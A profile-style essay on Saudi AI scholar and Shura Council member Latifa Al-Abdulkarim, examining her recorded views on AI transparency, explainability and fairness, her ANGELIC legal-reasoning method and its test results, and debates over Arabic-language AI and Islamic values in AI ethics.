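# Latifa Al-Abdulkarim on AI ethics principles and responsible AI

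## Who Latifa Al-Abdulkarim is and where her views are recorded

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim (Arabic: لطيفة العبدالكريم) is a Saudi computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and law. In 2020 King Salman appointed her to the Shura Council, the consultative assembly that English-language sources often call the Saudi parliament. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose her for his High-level Advisory Body on AI. English sources also spell her surname AlAbdulkarim and Al-Abdulkareem.

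Her public work concerns AI ethics principles, which are general standards that AI systems and the people responsible for them should meet. Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it meets these principles and its owners can show that it does. Five principles matter most for her record. Transparency is openness about an AI system's design, training and use throughout its life. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output. For example, a bank is transparent if it publishes what data it used to train its credit model, and explainability lets it tell a rejected applicant the reasons for the model's output. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats or represents people and groups. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for what the system does. Human oversight means that people can monitor,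 correct and overrule the system.

Al-Abdulkarim chaired a session in Riyadh in December 2024. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, recalled there that discussions around the UN advisory body had involved many terms without agreed international definitions, including fairness, safety and transparency. Al-Abdulkarim later called for a scientific consensus on definitions, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI* (2024).

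### Career

Al-Abdulkarim took her first degree in computer science at King Saud University in Riyadh in 2004 and did her graduate work at the University of Liverpool, according to Saudipedia's *Latifa Mohammed al-Abdulkarim* (2023), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopaedia. Her master's degree dealt with dialogues in multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that act independently and have to communicate. Her doctorate, in 2017, was in AI and law, the part of her career that best explains her later interest in explainability. She developed ANGELIC, a method for building programs that decide legal cases and show their reasons, and applied it to several areas of UK law with the information company Thomson Reuters and the law firm Weightmans, according to the World Economic Forum's *Latifa AlAbdulkarim*. Courts are expected to give reasons for their verdicts, and so are programs that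 predict them. She had worked for years on making such programs explain their decisions before she held public office.

Al-Abdulkarim became an assistant professor at King Saud University in 2017 and was also an AI consultant at the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology from 2018 to 2019. Her biographies describe the government work in grander terms. *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, her speaker page at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, credits her with "leading the national strategic direction of AI and AI governance" and with contributions to the G20's AI policy. Her World Economic Forum biography has the same passage word for word, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim* has a close variant. All three probably derive from one text that she or her office supplied, so their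 agreement is little extra evidence. If the description is even roughly right, she helped shape the Saudi AI policy that she now praises at conferences, which makes her praise less independent.

### The Shura Council

The king chooses the members of the Shura Council, which now has 150 besides its speaker. Under the council's 1992 law, members serve four-year terms by the Islamic calendar. Since 2013 women have had to hold at least a fifth of the seats. The council reviews draft laws, treaties and the annual reports of ministries. It can also propose laws and amendments, but it cannot enact them. Its resolutions go to the king, and laws take effect by royal decree.

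Al-Abdulkarim joined on 20 October 2020 and has sat on the committee for transport, communications and information technology. She described the work at a round table of parliamentarians at the 2023 IGF in Kyoto, for which the IGF (2023) published captions. She said members propose new laws, review and amend others, and oversee the bodies that carry them out. She acknowledged that the Saudi data protection law had taken almost ten years. Drawing on her research in legal analysis, she also said she wanted parliaments to use AI tools to summarise and compare legislation.

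The word "parliament" can mislead here, because Al-Abdulkarim was not elected and her chamber is advisory. In Kyoto she sat beside Brando Benifei of the European Parliament and Sumana Shrestha of Nepal's parliament, and the moderator asked all three a question that assumed voters in their own countries had elected them. According to her profile at MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, she "leads the drafting and review of regulations" on data and emerging technologies. That role gives her much less power than it would in a legislature with the final word on its laws.

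It is uncertain which of these posts she holds in late 2026. The latest dated evidence for her Shura seat is the IGF's *Ms. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim* (2024), the programme page for the Riyadh session of 16 December 2024, which lists her as a member. Her first term had ended by then, so the listing implies a second, which would run until 2028. No dated source from 2025 or 2026 confirms the second term or her university post. Her work on the UN advisory body ended when the body delivered its final report in September 2024.

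### The UNESCO and UN expert bodies

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed Al-Abdulkarim to its Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics in 2020. The group wrote the first draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Government representatives then revised the draft, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The Recommendation, which is not binding, sets out shared values, principles that follow from them, and policy areas in which governments should act.

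In Kyoto, she said that around 24 drafters from different regions and professions had disagreed over which values and principles to choose and how to distinguish the two. They negotiated until they had a common list. She was proud of the result and called it the first global standard on AI. She did not say which side she had taken in any of these disputes, and her positions cannot be inferred from the adopted text, because it was negotiated first by the experts and then by governments.

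The UN advisory body worked in a similar way. Guterres announced its 39 members, drawn from governments, companies, civil society and universities, in late October 2023. Saudi media presented the appointment as a national one, and Ajel News wrote in *Saudi Arabia Selected to Be Member of United Nations AI Advisory Body* (2023) that Al-Abdulkarim "will represent" the Kingdom. But under the UN's terms, members served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office within the UN secretariat. The members presented the report as a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

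Neither text is therefore evidence of what Al-Abdulkarim in particular believes, since her signature on a joint document shows only that she found it acceptable. Compliments from colleagues don't establish her views either. Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which leads national AI policy, called her "a very active member" of the UN body on stage in Riyadh, but didn't mention any position she had argued for as a member.

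### The record of her views

Text records of three IGF sessions contain her own words at some length. At the Kyoto round table of October 2023, she spoke as a panellist about how to regulate a fast-moving technology, what parliaments can do, and how a country can adapt the UNESCO principles. On 16 December 2024, in Riyadh, she moderated the high-level session on transparency and explainability. Her panellists were Bogdan-Martin, Alghamdi, the Moroccan digital minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the UN under-secretary-general Li Junhua and the Chinese engineer Gong Ke. The next day she moderated a meeting between parliamentarians and three people from industry: Ivana Bartoletti of the consultancy Wipro, Basma Ammari of Meta and Fuad Siddiqui of the consultancy EY. The captions of that meeting, in the IGF's *Researching at the frontier* (2024), cover privacy, the choice between new AI laws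 and existing ones, and the part that companies should play.

Her other appearances are recorded mostly as titles and dates. In 2018 she spoke at the ITU in Geneva on trust in AI, and in 2019 in Dubai on the global governance of AI. She also gave a talk on transparency in Supreme Court decisions at the Technical University of Munich, according to Saudipedia. On 8 March 2021 UNESCO and the World Economic Forum held an online panel on gender equality and women's leadership in AI, which BigDATAwire's *UNESCO and World Economic Forum Hosting ‘Breaking Through Bias in AI’* (2021) announced a week ahead. KICTANet's *Girl Trouble* lists her among the panellists. On 13 February 2024 she shared a ten-minute slot on AI and public policy with the head of the Dubai Future Foundation, according to the programme entry for the World Governments Summit's *Deep Learning* (2024). These entries show which subjects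 organisers associated with her, but not what she argued. No text of her words has turned up for the IGF's 2022 high-level track, the Global AI Summits that SDAIA hosts in Riyadh, or interviews in Arabic.

Her research papers, most of them written with colleagues, are more exact than anything she has said on stage, but they concern programs for legal reasoning and seldom cover general questions of AI policy. Many introductions of her begin with her honours, which contain none of her arguments. She appeared on the 2020 list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics and, separately, in a Forbes article on women defining the AI movement of this century. KICTANet mistakenly credits Forbes with both.

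### How far a moderator's remarks show her own position

Two of the three long texts come from sessions that she chaired, and much of what a chair says is courtesy. In Riyadh she thanked or congratulated almost every speaker. After Seghrouchni listed many obstacles to explainable AI, including a shortage of talent, models with billions of parameters and the poor quality of data gathered from the internet, Al-Abdulkarim replied "I totally agree with you" and moved on to the next speaker. Her reply does not show which obstacles she had in mind or whether she had weighed any of them. Her restatements of panellists' points are also weak evidence of her own views, although her choice of what to repeat does show what caught her attention.

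Gong had proposed five steps towards transparent AI, including training for officials and the public, and technical tools for checking systems. Al-Abdulkarim replied, "I believe that we are lacking" experts worldwide who can work out technical solutions for transparency and explainability. Later in the hour she returned to the point and asked for more people with the technical skills for responsible AI. The claim can safely be treated as her own view because she offered it unprompted, put it in the first person, and repeated it.

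Her questions need more caution as evidence of her views. On 17 December she asked Ammari whether principles or risks make the better basis for regulation. Under a risk-based law, such as the European Union's AI Act, duties increase with the danger of a given use, whereas a principles-based regime sets general standards and leaves regulators to apply them case by case. Al-Abdulkarim said she had discussed the matter with regulators for a long time. Ammari chose principles and added that the two go hand in hand. Al-Abdulkarim's only comment, as they talked over each other, was that a risk-based approach would be very detailed, which could be praise or a complaint. The exchange shows that the choice interested her, but not which approach she preferred.

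The Kyoto captions are better evidence because she was answering questions there, though she did not always speak for herself. She was clearly giving her own view when she said "I personally strongly believe" that old regulatory habits do not suit new technology. When she turned to Saudi Arabia, she switched to "we" and described what the government had done, reporting policy as a member of a state body. The limits of that role showed when a man from Pakistan asked what rules could stop governments from shutting down the internet for political gain. She answered that her own country did not have the problem, and suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments, take it up with countries that did. An appointed member speaking abroad has good reasons to avoid criticising her government, so her silence on a Saudi policy is weak evidence that she approves of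 it.

### Errors in the transcripts

The IGF warns that its captions "should not be treated as an authoritative record", and errors are easy to find. The Kyoto captions have "console member" for "council member" and "the PTPL" for the PDPL, the Saudi data protection law. The captions of 17 December drop a letter from her name and have her announcing a discussion on how to balance "information and regulation", where she almost certainly said "innovation". They also leave the last question from the floor and parts of an earlier contribution untranslated into English.

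The session on transparency and explainability is harder to source. The IGF's caption page under that title, *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI* (2024), contains the forum's opening speeches instead, and Al-Abdulkarim does not appear in it. The remaining source is Digital Watch, a service of the Swiss-Maltese organisation DiploFoundation, which uses AI to generate its session reports from recordings. Its page combines a transcript with a long automatic summary, and only the transcript is fit to use. The summary wrongly identifies Li Junhua as UN Secretary-General. It also reports a disagreement between Bogdan-Martin and Seghrouchni over how much data AI needs, based on a remark about development goals in which Bogdan-Martin did not discuss the amount of data. It adds words to a quotation from Seghrouchni about Morocco's languages, and its list of each speaker's arguments omits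 Al-Abdulkarim.

The transcript also has errors, such as "ChargePT" for ChatGPT, and some of them affect the substance. Alghamdi tells the audience that Saudi government bodies have set up 25 AI offices, and a moment later Al-Abdulkarim congratulates him on 225. One of them may have misspoken, or the software may have transcribed a number wrongly. Only the recording could show which.

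## Explaining AI decisions and testing whether they can be trusted

At the Riyadh session of 16 December 2024, Al-Abdulkarim placed transparency "throughout the whole AI life cycle" and described explainability as "reasoning and justifying the outcome", according to the Digital Watch transcript. She adopted both parts of this definition from other panelists. Bogdan-Martin had said that transparency covers how people design, train and deploy a system, and explainability covers how and why it produces particular outcomes. Seghrouchni had then said that explainability means justifying a system's decision, much as a court has to explain its judgment. Al-Abdulkarim summarized Bogdan-Martin's stages in one phrase and kept Seghrouchni's verb, "justify".

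A company can satisfy one of the two ideas without the other. A bank that publishes everything about its credit model may still not tell a refused applicant why it turned her down. If it tells her only that her postcode lowered her score, she has a reason but cannot find out whether the bank checked the model on people from her district.

In the same case, "Your postcode lowered your score" may be a true account of what produced the refusal without justifying it, since a postcode is a poor ground for thinking that a particular person will not repay. Bogdan-Martin's version of explainability requires only the true account, while Al-Abdulkarim's wording also requires a justification. Lawyers expect the same of a judge, whose reasons must be ones that the law recognises. Her training in AI and law may explain her wording, but this is an inference, because she did not mention her research when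 she gave the definition.

### How much detail to give

She then added a qualification that none of the panellists had raised. She said that even systems that give reasons face a challenge over trust, and that "We don't want to provide too detailed answer". Her next words were "that will increase the trust maybe for the end users". It is unclear what "that" refers to. She may have meant that a detailed answer leads users to trust a system more than they should, or that users will trust a system more if it leaves out the detail.

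Al-Abdulkarim's remark is slightly more likely to be a plea for simplicity than a warning about unearned trust. Bogdan-Martin had presented trust as something to build, and nobody had yet suggested that users might have too much of it. But Al-Abdulkarim began with "However" and called the matter a challenge, which fits a warning. She cited no evidence for either claim.

Both readings favour shorter explanations, but they need different evidence. Testing for unearned trust means measuring how often people accept wrong answers. If the hope is instead that brevity builds trust, a rise in trust is good only when the system deserves it. An experiment could check both by randomly assigning loan officers to get no reasons, short reasons or long reasons for recommendations on the same applications, then counting separately how many right and wrong recommendations they accept.

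A made-up example shows why accepted recommendations should be counted separately depending on whether they were right or wrong. Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 applications. Officers who see no reasons accept 64 of the right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. They overrule the other 12 wrong ones, so they decide 76 applications correctly. Officers who see long reasons accept 70 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. They accept 88 recommendations instead of 72, and a survey would probably find that they trust the system more, but they decide only 72 applications correctly.

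An explanation's length may also matter less than whether the reader can check it. An applicant who learns that the bank recorded her income as half its real level can correct the error. She would find nothing to dispute in a list of 200 numerical weights, though an auditor might need all of them. How much detail is too much therefore depends on who is reading the explanation and what they need to do with it.

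### How ANGELIC reaches a verdict

An ANGELIC program prints reasons that a lawyer can check line by line. Al-Abdulkarim set out the technique with Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon of the University of Liverpool in *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016). In her doctoral thesis, *Representation Of Case Law For Argumentative Reasoning* (2017), she took the name from "ADF for kNowledGe Encapsulation of Legal Information from Cases". An ADF, or abstract dialectical framework, is a network of statements, each with its own rule for when to accept it.

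An analyst starts from decided cases and describes each one as a list of factors, which are recurring patterns of fact that favour one side. In American trade secrets law, a signed promise not to disclose the information favours the company that sues, and a lack of security measures favours the defendant. The analyst groups the factors under broader statements, such as that the company made efforts to keep its information secret. Those statements are grouped under the issues that a court has to settle, and the issues under the verdict. In a trade secrets case, the issues are whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it.

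Every statement above the factors gets an acceptance condition, which is a list of tests in order of priority with a default at the end. For example, the program rejects the statement "efforts to maintain secrecy" if the company took no security measures, waived confidentiality, or disclosed the information in public, unless restrictions on outsiders protected the disclosed information. If none of these tests leads to rejection, the program tests for grounds to accept the statement, and rejects it by default if there are none.

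Formally, the framework is a triple (S, L, C), where S is the set of statements, L is the set of links between them, and C contains a condition for each statement. Each condition is a function that takes the accepted statements immediately below its own statement and returns true or false. The networks in the 2016 work have no loops, so a given list of factors always leads to exactly one verdict. The analyst rewrites the conditions in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The program works through the network and prints a line for each statement it decides.

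*Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, makes a small example. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued, and the court found for Pierson because Post had never had possession of the animal. Bench-Capon, in *Representing Popov v Hayashi with Dimensions and Factors*, coded the case with factors that include "not caught", "hot pursuit" and a discourteous interference by Pierson. Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors built on that analysis, and their top-level rule reads:

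Plaintiff wins if NOT NoBlame AND (Ownership OR (RightToPursue AND IllegalAct))

"NoBlame" covers a defendant who had no part in the interference, so it does not help Pierson. The remaining conditions, slightly simplified, give these results for Post:

| Statement | Condition for accepting it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Post caught the animal, or it was vermin and he was in hot pursuit | No |
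| Ownership | Post captured it, an accepted convention made it his, or it lived on his land | No |
| Right to pursue | Post owned the land, or was in hot pursuit with a good motive and Pierson had no better one | Yes |
| Illegal act | Someone assaulted Post, or Pierson's antisocial act was also a trespass | No |
| Verdict for Post | The rule above | No |

Post may have had a right to pursue the fox, but Pierson's conduct on open land was merely rude, not a trespass. The program reaches the same verdict as the court, in favor of Pierson.

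The result in the first row depends on the analyst not coding the fox as vermin. If the analyst adds that factor, hot pursuit counts as capture, capture gives ownership, and Post wins. The fox's status as vermin was in dispute. Post's declaration described the fox as one of "those noxious beasts", according to the text in the Ames Foundation's *Establishing the Distinction Between Meus and Tuus*, and the dissenting opinion rested on the value of hunting vermin. The program would print equally orderly reasons for either verdict, because it explains only how the factors lead to the outcome, after a person has decided which factors are present.

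The Liverpool group knew about this weakness. *Adding Dimensions and Facts to ADF Representation of Legal Cases*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, replaces factors that are simply present or absent with scores from 0 to 10 on nine scales, such as the closeness of the pursuit and the value of the quarry. The user separately chooses which legal authority to follow, and that choice sets how close a pursuit must come to count as capture. Working through the published steps gives Post 5 out of 10 under the strict rule, which the paper attributes to the majority. If the user selects Livingston, the dissenting judge, the same facts give Post 10. Anyone who uses the program can therefore see the disputed choice of law. The three acknowledged that the scores on the scales still depend on the analyst's judgement.

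### Accuracy and the hearing-loss program

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tested the 2016 method on 47 cases. The largest group was 32 American trade secrets cases, which other researchers had already broken down into factors. The first version of the program decided 25 of these correctly, or 78 per cent. Five of the seven errors came from a factor for information that a competitor could work out by taking the product apart. When that factor was present, the program never let the company suing win. The researchers used the program's printed reasons to find the faulty branch, then found the missing exceptions in the original judgments. A company could still win if, for example, its product was unique or the defendant had used restricted materials. Adding those exceptions raised the total to 29, and changing the factors of two individual cases raised it to 31, or 97 per cent.

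The rise from 25 to 31 shows that the program is easy to repair, but is weak evidence that it would predict the outcome of a new case. The researchers found the exceptions by reading the cases the program got wrong, then recounted the results for the same cases. They warned that they would need a reasonably large set of test cases to guard against overfitting, which means adjusting a program so closely to known examples that it does worse on others. Atkinson's slides for a wider audience, *How research in AI and Law is automating legal work*, gave the result as 31 out of 32 and left out the first run.

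The other two groups were smaller. The program correctly decided all five cases in the wild animals group, including one about a baseball. In a shorter account, *Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks to Argue about Legal Cases*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) acknowledged that there were too few of these cases to evaluate the program as a decision-maker. The third group was ten US Supreme Court cases on when police may search a vehicle without a warrant. No one had fully analysed these cases into factors, so the researchers did so from the judgments, and the program decided nine of the ten correctly.

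The program got only one case wrong, *California v. Acevedo* (1991), in which the court abandoned a rule from two earlier cases about searching containers inside cars. The program applied the old rule, and its output included the full reasoning, which would have looked careful to any reader even though the court was about to discard that rule. The researchers therefore recommended the method only for settled areas of law.

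They also acknowledged limits in the explanations. The program reports only the winning line of argument, so the losing party cannot see how its own arguments were treated. It cites no precedents, and the basic version leaves out the facts behind each factor. When the program falls back on a default, it prints "accepted that" before the statement, a feature that deserves wider use. In a case that Boeing won, for example, the program printed that the defendant had used questionable means, which a factor supported, but "accepted that" the information was valuable, which no factor supported. A refused borrower would benefit from the same distinction, because "we found that your income is unstable" and "we had no evidence about your income" call for different replies.

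Al-Abdulkarim and her colleagues wrote in 2016 that the true test of such a method is practical use. She and colleagues later worked with the law firm Weightmans on a program for claims of noise-induced hearing loss. Their method let them include general principles of negligence that experts draw from the leading decisions, without tying every rule to one precedent. As before, people supplied the knowledge, without a learning algorithm. The accuracy figures from the American cases do not apply to this program, which covers a different area of law in a different country. Her World Economic Forum biography describes ANGELIC as a way to predict opinions of the US Supreme Court, but that fits only one of its three original test areas, vehicle searches.

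### Reasons from a large language model

The reasons an ANGELIC program gives are the ones that determined its verdict, because the same rules produce both. A large language model computes its answer using billions of numerical parameters, and no one can follow the calculation by reading them, as Seghrouchni pointed out in Riyadh. When a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates more text by the same process. That text may describe what determined the answer, or it may be a sound argument for an answer the model reached in some other way.

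A user can check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by changing the facts one at a time, without seeing inside the model. Suppose a model decides against Post and gives as its reason that he never caught the fox. If the user puts the fox in Post's trap and the verdict stays the same, the stated reason did not decide it. If the verdict changes when Post and Pierson swap surnames, something the model left out of its explanation affected it. An ANGELIC program cannot fail the surname test, since surnames are not among its factors. When a language model passes such tests, that is evidence about the cases tried and perhaps others like them, but not a guarantee.

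The two approaches can also work together. Researchers had combined frameworks like ANGELIC with machine learning by 2022. A language model could read the documents and propose the factors, and a program of the ANGELIC kind could apply the conditions and print the reasons. The final steps would be as open to inspection as they were in 2016. But the language model would label the fox as vermin or not, and that one label can determine the outcome of *Pierson v Post*. It might be safer for the model to draft the factors and conditions once, and for lawyers to check them before anyone runs the program on a real dispute.

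In Riyadh, Gong made a related proposal to move from models driven purely by data to models driven by both data and structured knowledge, such as decision trees. Although this gave Al-Abdulkarim a natural opening to bring in her own research, her reply singled out his other suggestion, technologies that protect privacy. Given her background, she may well favour combined systems, but her reply does not show it.

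### Metrics and a new Turing test

Al-Abdulkarim's most distinctive proposal in Riyadh was for studies to find out which metrics explainability and transparency need "for each context or application". Bogdan-Martin had just spoken about standards without mentioning metrics, so the idea can fairly be credited to Al-Abdulkarim. She returned to it near the end, when she asked Seghrouchni which "empirical methodologies" should take priority in 2025. Her call for agreed definitions owes more to the panel, since Gong had made consensus the first of his five steps. But she asked for a scientific consensus, while he wanted policymakers, companies, academics and civil society to reach one together.

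Everyone can define explainability as the ability to give reasons and still measure it differently for each use, because the test of good reasons depends on who receives them. For loan decisions, a researcher could ask refused applicants what they would have to change to be approved, then check their answers against the model. For a program that assesses legal claims, a researcher might measure how often a lawyer can find the faulty step in a wrong decision. A system could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so a single international ranking of systems by explainability would mean very little.

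Al-Abdulkarim had opened the session by asking whether the Turing test is still valid or whether the world needs "a new trust version" to check for trustworthy AI, a question she described as her own. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if it passes for human, but this is little evidence that anyone should rely on it, since people can be wrong or dishonest. She did not say what the new version should contain.

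A useful test of trust needs cases with known answers. It would have to measure how often the system is right, whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and whether its stated reasons pass checks like the surname swap. It would also have to include the people who use the system and count how many of its mistakes they catch. Just asking judges whether they trust the system after a conversation would not work, because that would reward persuasiveness. The invented loan officers who read long reasons would have rated the system highly while making worse decisions.

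Combining all this into one score would hide what users most need to know. The first trade secrets program decided 78 per cent of cases correctly. It was right in all ten cases that defendants won but in only 15 of the 22 (68 per cent) won by the companies that sued, so every error favoured the defendant. To merge the two rates, someone must decide how much worse it is to reject a good claim than to accept a bad one, and the insurer and the injured worker in a hearing-loss case are unlikely to agree on that.

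## Fairness, language, and cultural and religious values

When a program's errors all fall on one group, fairness is at stake as well as accuracy. In the trade secrets cases that group was one side in a lawsuit, but it may also be the speakers of a language. Al-Abdulkarim did not define fairness at either Riyadh session. Her relevant remarks were brief comments about language and culture.

### Her remarks in Riyadh

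On language, Al-Abdulkarim took up a point from Seghrouchni, who argued on 16 December 2024 that inclusive AI has to cover all the world's languages. Seghrouchni said that nobody can ask everyone to speak English, and that a language carries the culture of its speakers. Seghrouchni counted about 800 dialects across Africa and three languages in Morocco, and added that some languages lack the basic resources programmers need. Al-Abdulkarim replied that including "all the data sets in all the languages" would be "very crucial", according to the Digital Watch transcript.

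She probably meant that every language needs data good enough to build on, since no developer could provide every dataset in every language, as her phrase literally requires. That reading would fit Seghrouchni's later advice to use small, clean, specialised datasets, and the accompanying warning that a model built for Arabic will not work equally well in another dialect.

The panel had less influence on her remark about culture. Alghamdi had just described the Saudi ethics framework, its badges for organisations and the country's work with UNESCO, without mentioning culture. Al-Abdulkarim congratulated him and added that the Saudi effort also took account of culture and aimed at "context-based AI systems", all within the ethical guidelines "that we are working on here in Saudi Arabia". She gave no example. The remark led into her next question, about Morocco as a cultural crossroads, so she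 may have made it partly to change the subject.

The guidelines in that sentence are Saudi. She did not say what should happen if they conflict with international human rights standards, perhaps because she assumed they would not. The organisers listed human rights first among the priorities for AI ethics in their session description on the IGF programme page, but she did not use the phrase "human rights" during the hour.

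The next day, Ammari said more directly that if training data comes only from the Global North, "my culture and my history" are missing from the result. Ammari later suggested that governments digitise their national archives, without personal details, so that models can learn from local languages, music and history. Al-Abdulkarim commented on neither point, according to the IGF captions. When a member of the audience asked how to stop algorithms from discriminating by race, religion or ethnicity, Al-Abdulkarim summarised the question as one about knowing more about the algorithm. She was grouping several questions with little time left, so she may not have meant anything by leaving out discrimination.

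She came closest to the subject when she said that countries importing technology face risks they did not choose. These could include a foreign chatbot's assumptions about family life. But she gave no example, and she may have meant the geopolitical risks she had mentioned earlier in the session.

### Three demands on an Arabic chatbot

People who call for AI that suits Arabic speakers may want it to work as well in Arabic as in English, to represent Arab cultures accurately, or to follow local values when it gives advice. The first two are matters of fairness in the ordinary sense, because they concern how a system treats and represents people. The third concerns whose values should guide the system.

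Suppose a 28-year-old woman in Riyadh asks a chatbot, in her own dialect, whether she can marry a man her father has rejected. To work equally well across languages, the chatbot has to understand her and answer her as fully as it would an English speaker.

An answer also has to get the culture right, which is hard because the rules differ between countries and schools of Islamic law. Under Saudi Arabia's Personal Status Law of 2022, a guardian, normally the father, concludes a woman's marriage contract, but a court can transfer the role if he refuses without good reason. Morocco has let adult women conclude their own contracts since 2004. The Hanafi school of Sunni law traditionally allows an adult woman to marry without a guardian, while the other three main Sunni schools require one. Telling a woman that "Islam requires your father's consent" would therefore be a poor answer, even if many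 of her neighbours agreed with it.

A developer who wants the chatbot to follow local values might make it urge her to accept her father's decision and say nothing about the court. The chatbot would then follow one local value but mislead her about local law. Another developer might make it tell her that the marriage is none of her father's business, which is also a value judgement, and one that many Saudis would reject. Either chatbot could use flawless Arabic, but that would only make its advice more persuasive.

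### Evidence on Arabic and Arab culture

An opinion piece in The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, shows how easily the demand for AI that works in Arabic gets mixed with the demand for AI that understands its speakers' culture. It criticizes chatbots that return gibberish and warns that people may drift into English for professional work. It also calls for AI that quotes the poet al-Mutanabbi and understands the subtext of "inshallah" (literally "God willing"). A chatbot that returns gibberish doesn't work in Arabic at all, but even one with perfect grammar can misunderstand its users if it takes every "inshallah" as a firm promise.

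Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi have since built a benchmark, ArabCulture-Dialogue, that covers some of these issues. It measures how well models understand and engage with Arab culture in 13 national dialects. When the university announced it in August 2026, The National (2026) reported that studies so far show a "striking gap", with many models understanding what Arabs say much better than they can speak as Arabs do in everyday life.

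That gap bears mainly on whether systems work equally well across languages. A user who writes in Moroccan Arabic and gets a reply in stiff formal Arabic has received worse service, even if the content is correct. But the gap is between understanding and speaking, and measuring one between Arabic and English would take matching tasks in both languages. The benchmark also covers culture, so it bears on accurate representation too. Developers cannot use it to decide which values a chatbot should act on, since a model could pass in all 13 dialects and still give the woman in Riyadh either kind of advice.

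The results for each dialect matter more than the average. A model could average 80 per cent by scoring 85 in twelve dialects and 20 in the thirteenth. Its owner could truthfully advertise that average even if speakers of the thirteenth dialect found the model useless. Anyone who shares Al-Abdulkarim's concern for all languages should want to see the lowest score.

More Arabic data does not always help. *UNDP AI trust talk*, a slide deck by a researcher who studies bias in Arabic language technology, recommends authentic Arabic data over translations because translated text can reproduce negative stereotypes about Arabs. A developer could meet the literal demand for data in every language by filling a dataset with machine-translated American articles. The model might then learn to describe Arabs as outsiders do, even if it became more fluent in Arabic.

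### Religious values and the Riyadh Charter

No statement by Al-Abdulkarim on Islamic or other religious values has turned up in English or Arabic. The closest remark found is a pleasantry at the end of the session on 16 December. Bogdan-Martin had described meeting Pope Francis, who said that AI needs a heart as well as a brain, and Al-Abdulkarim told the audience that "AI has heart too".

Saudi Arabia has an official text on the subject, the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). SDAIA and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Rabat, launched it in September 2024 at the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The Saudi National Commission for Education, Culture and Science worked with them. In March 2025, 53 ICESCO member countries approved it.

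Salim AlMalik, ICESCO's director-general, said in May 2025 that his organisation took on the drafting of the Charter because existing international charters did not take account of the Islamic world's values. He was speaking in Doha to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars of Islamic law. Senior scholars there praised the Charter and called for it to be circulated to all 57 member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics a Moral Compass* (2025).

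According to its sponsors, the Charter adds a religious foundation to the existing standards. The UNESCO Recommendation is based on human dignity and international human rights law, while the Charter is based on values that ICESCO regards as common to the Islamic world. Either foundation could support many of the same practical rules, such as a ban on chatbots that deceive their users. The choice of foundation matters when the two lead to different answers, as they may on marriage.

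AlMalik's complaint is a little awkward, because governments from the Islamic world had joined in adopting the UNESCO Recommendation in 2021, and Al-Abdulkarim was one of its expert drafters. But a government can accept a negotiated text that doesn't reflect all its values.

There is no documented sign that Al-Abdulkarim helped write the Charter, and her closest link to it is indirect. Alghamdi said in Paris in February 2025 that Saudi Arabia had hosted a consultation between the UN advisory body and representatives of more than 53 Islamic countries, and that such efforts culminated in the Charter. She belonged to the UN body and could have attended, but Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) does not mention her. When Alghamdi mentioned the Charter in front of her in December 2024, she replied only that the country would keep sharing its expertise and aligning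 with global initiatives. Her reply is weak evidence of what she thought of the Charter, because he had covered a dozen other subjects in the same answer.

### Local values and universal rights

Critics of appeals to local values worry that governments will use them to escape obligations. For example, Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 with the reservation that it was not bound by any term that contradicts Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a broad reservation left the extent of the Saudi commitment unclear. An AI standard with a similar exception for local values would be hard to audit, because nobody could tell in advance which of its requirements applied.

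It is also unclear who speaks for a culture. The woman in Riyadh and her father belong to the same culture. A government agency and an intergovernmental organisation launched the Charter, and neither can speak for every believer. Scholars who favour a religious approach disagree or have yet to decide. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Yaqeen Institute, argues that an Islamic approach is necessary but leaves many issues open to further ijtihad, or independent reasoning from the sources of Islamic law. A developer who programs in "the Islamic answer" to one of those issues is taking a side on a question that scholars have not settled.

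Defenders of local values reply that existing standards already contain one culture's assumptions. Abulaban and Belabes (2025), in *An analytical framework for an ethics of AI in Saudi Arabia*, argue that mainstream AI ethics is built around the individual and protecting privacy. They trace this outlook to John Stuart Mill's principle that people may live as they wish if they harm no one else. They contrast this with Article 10 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, under which the state is to strengthen family bonds and maintain Arab and Islamic family values. Their framework combines sharia, morality, law, ethics and technical matters, with sharia as the foundation.

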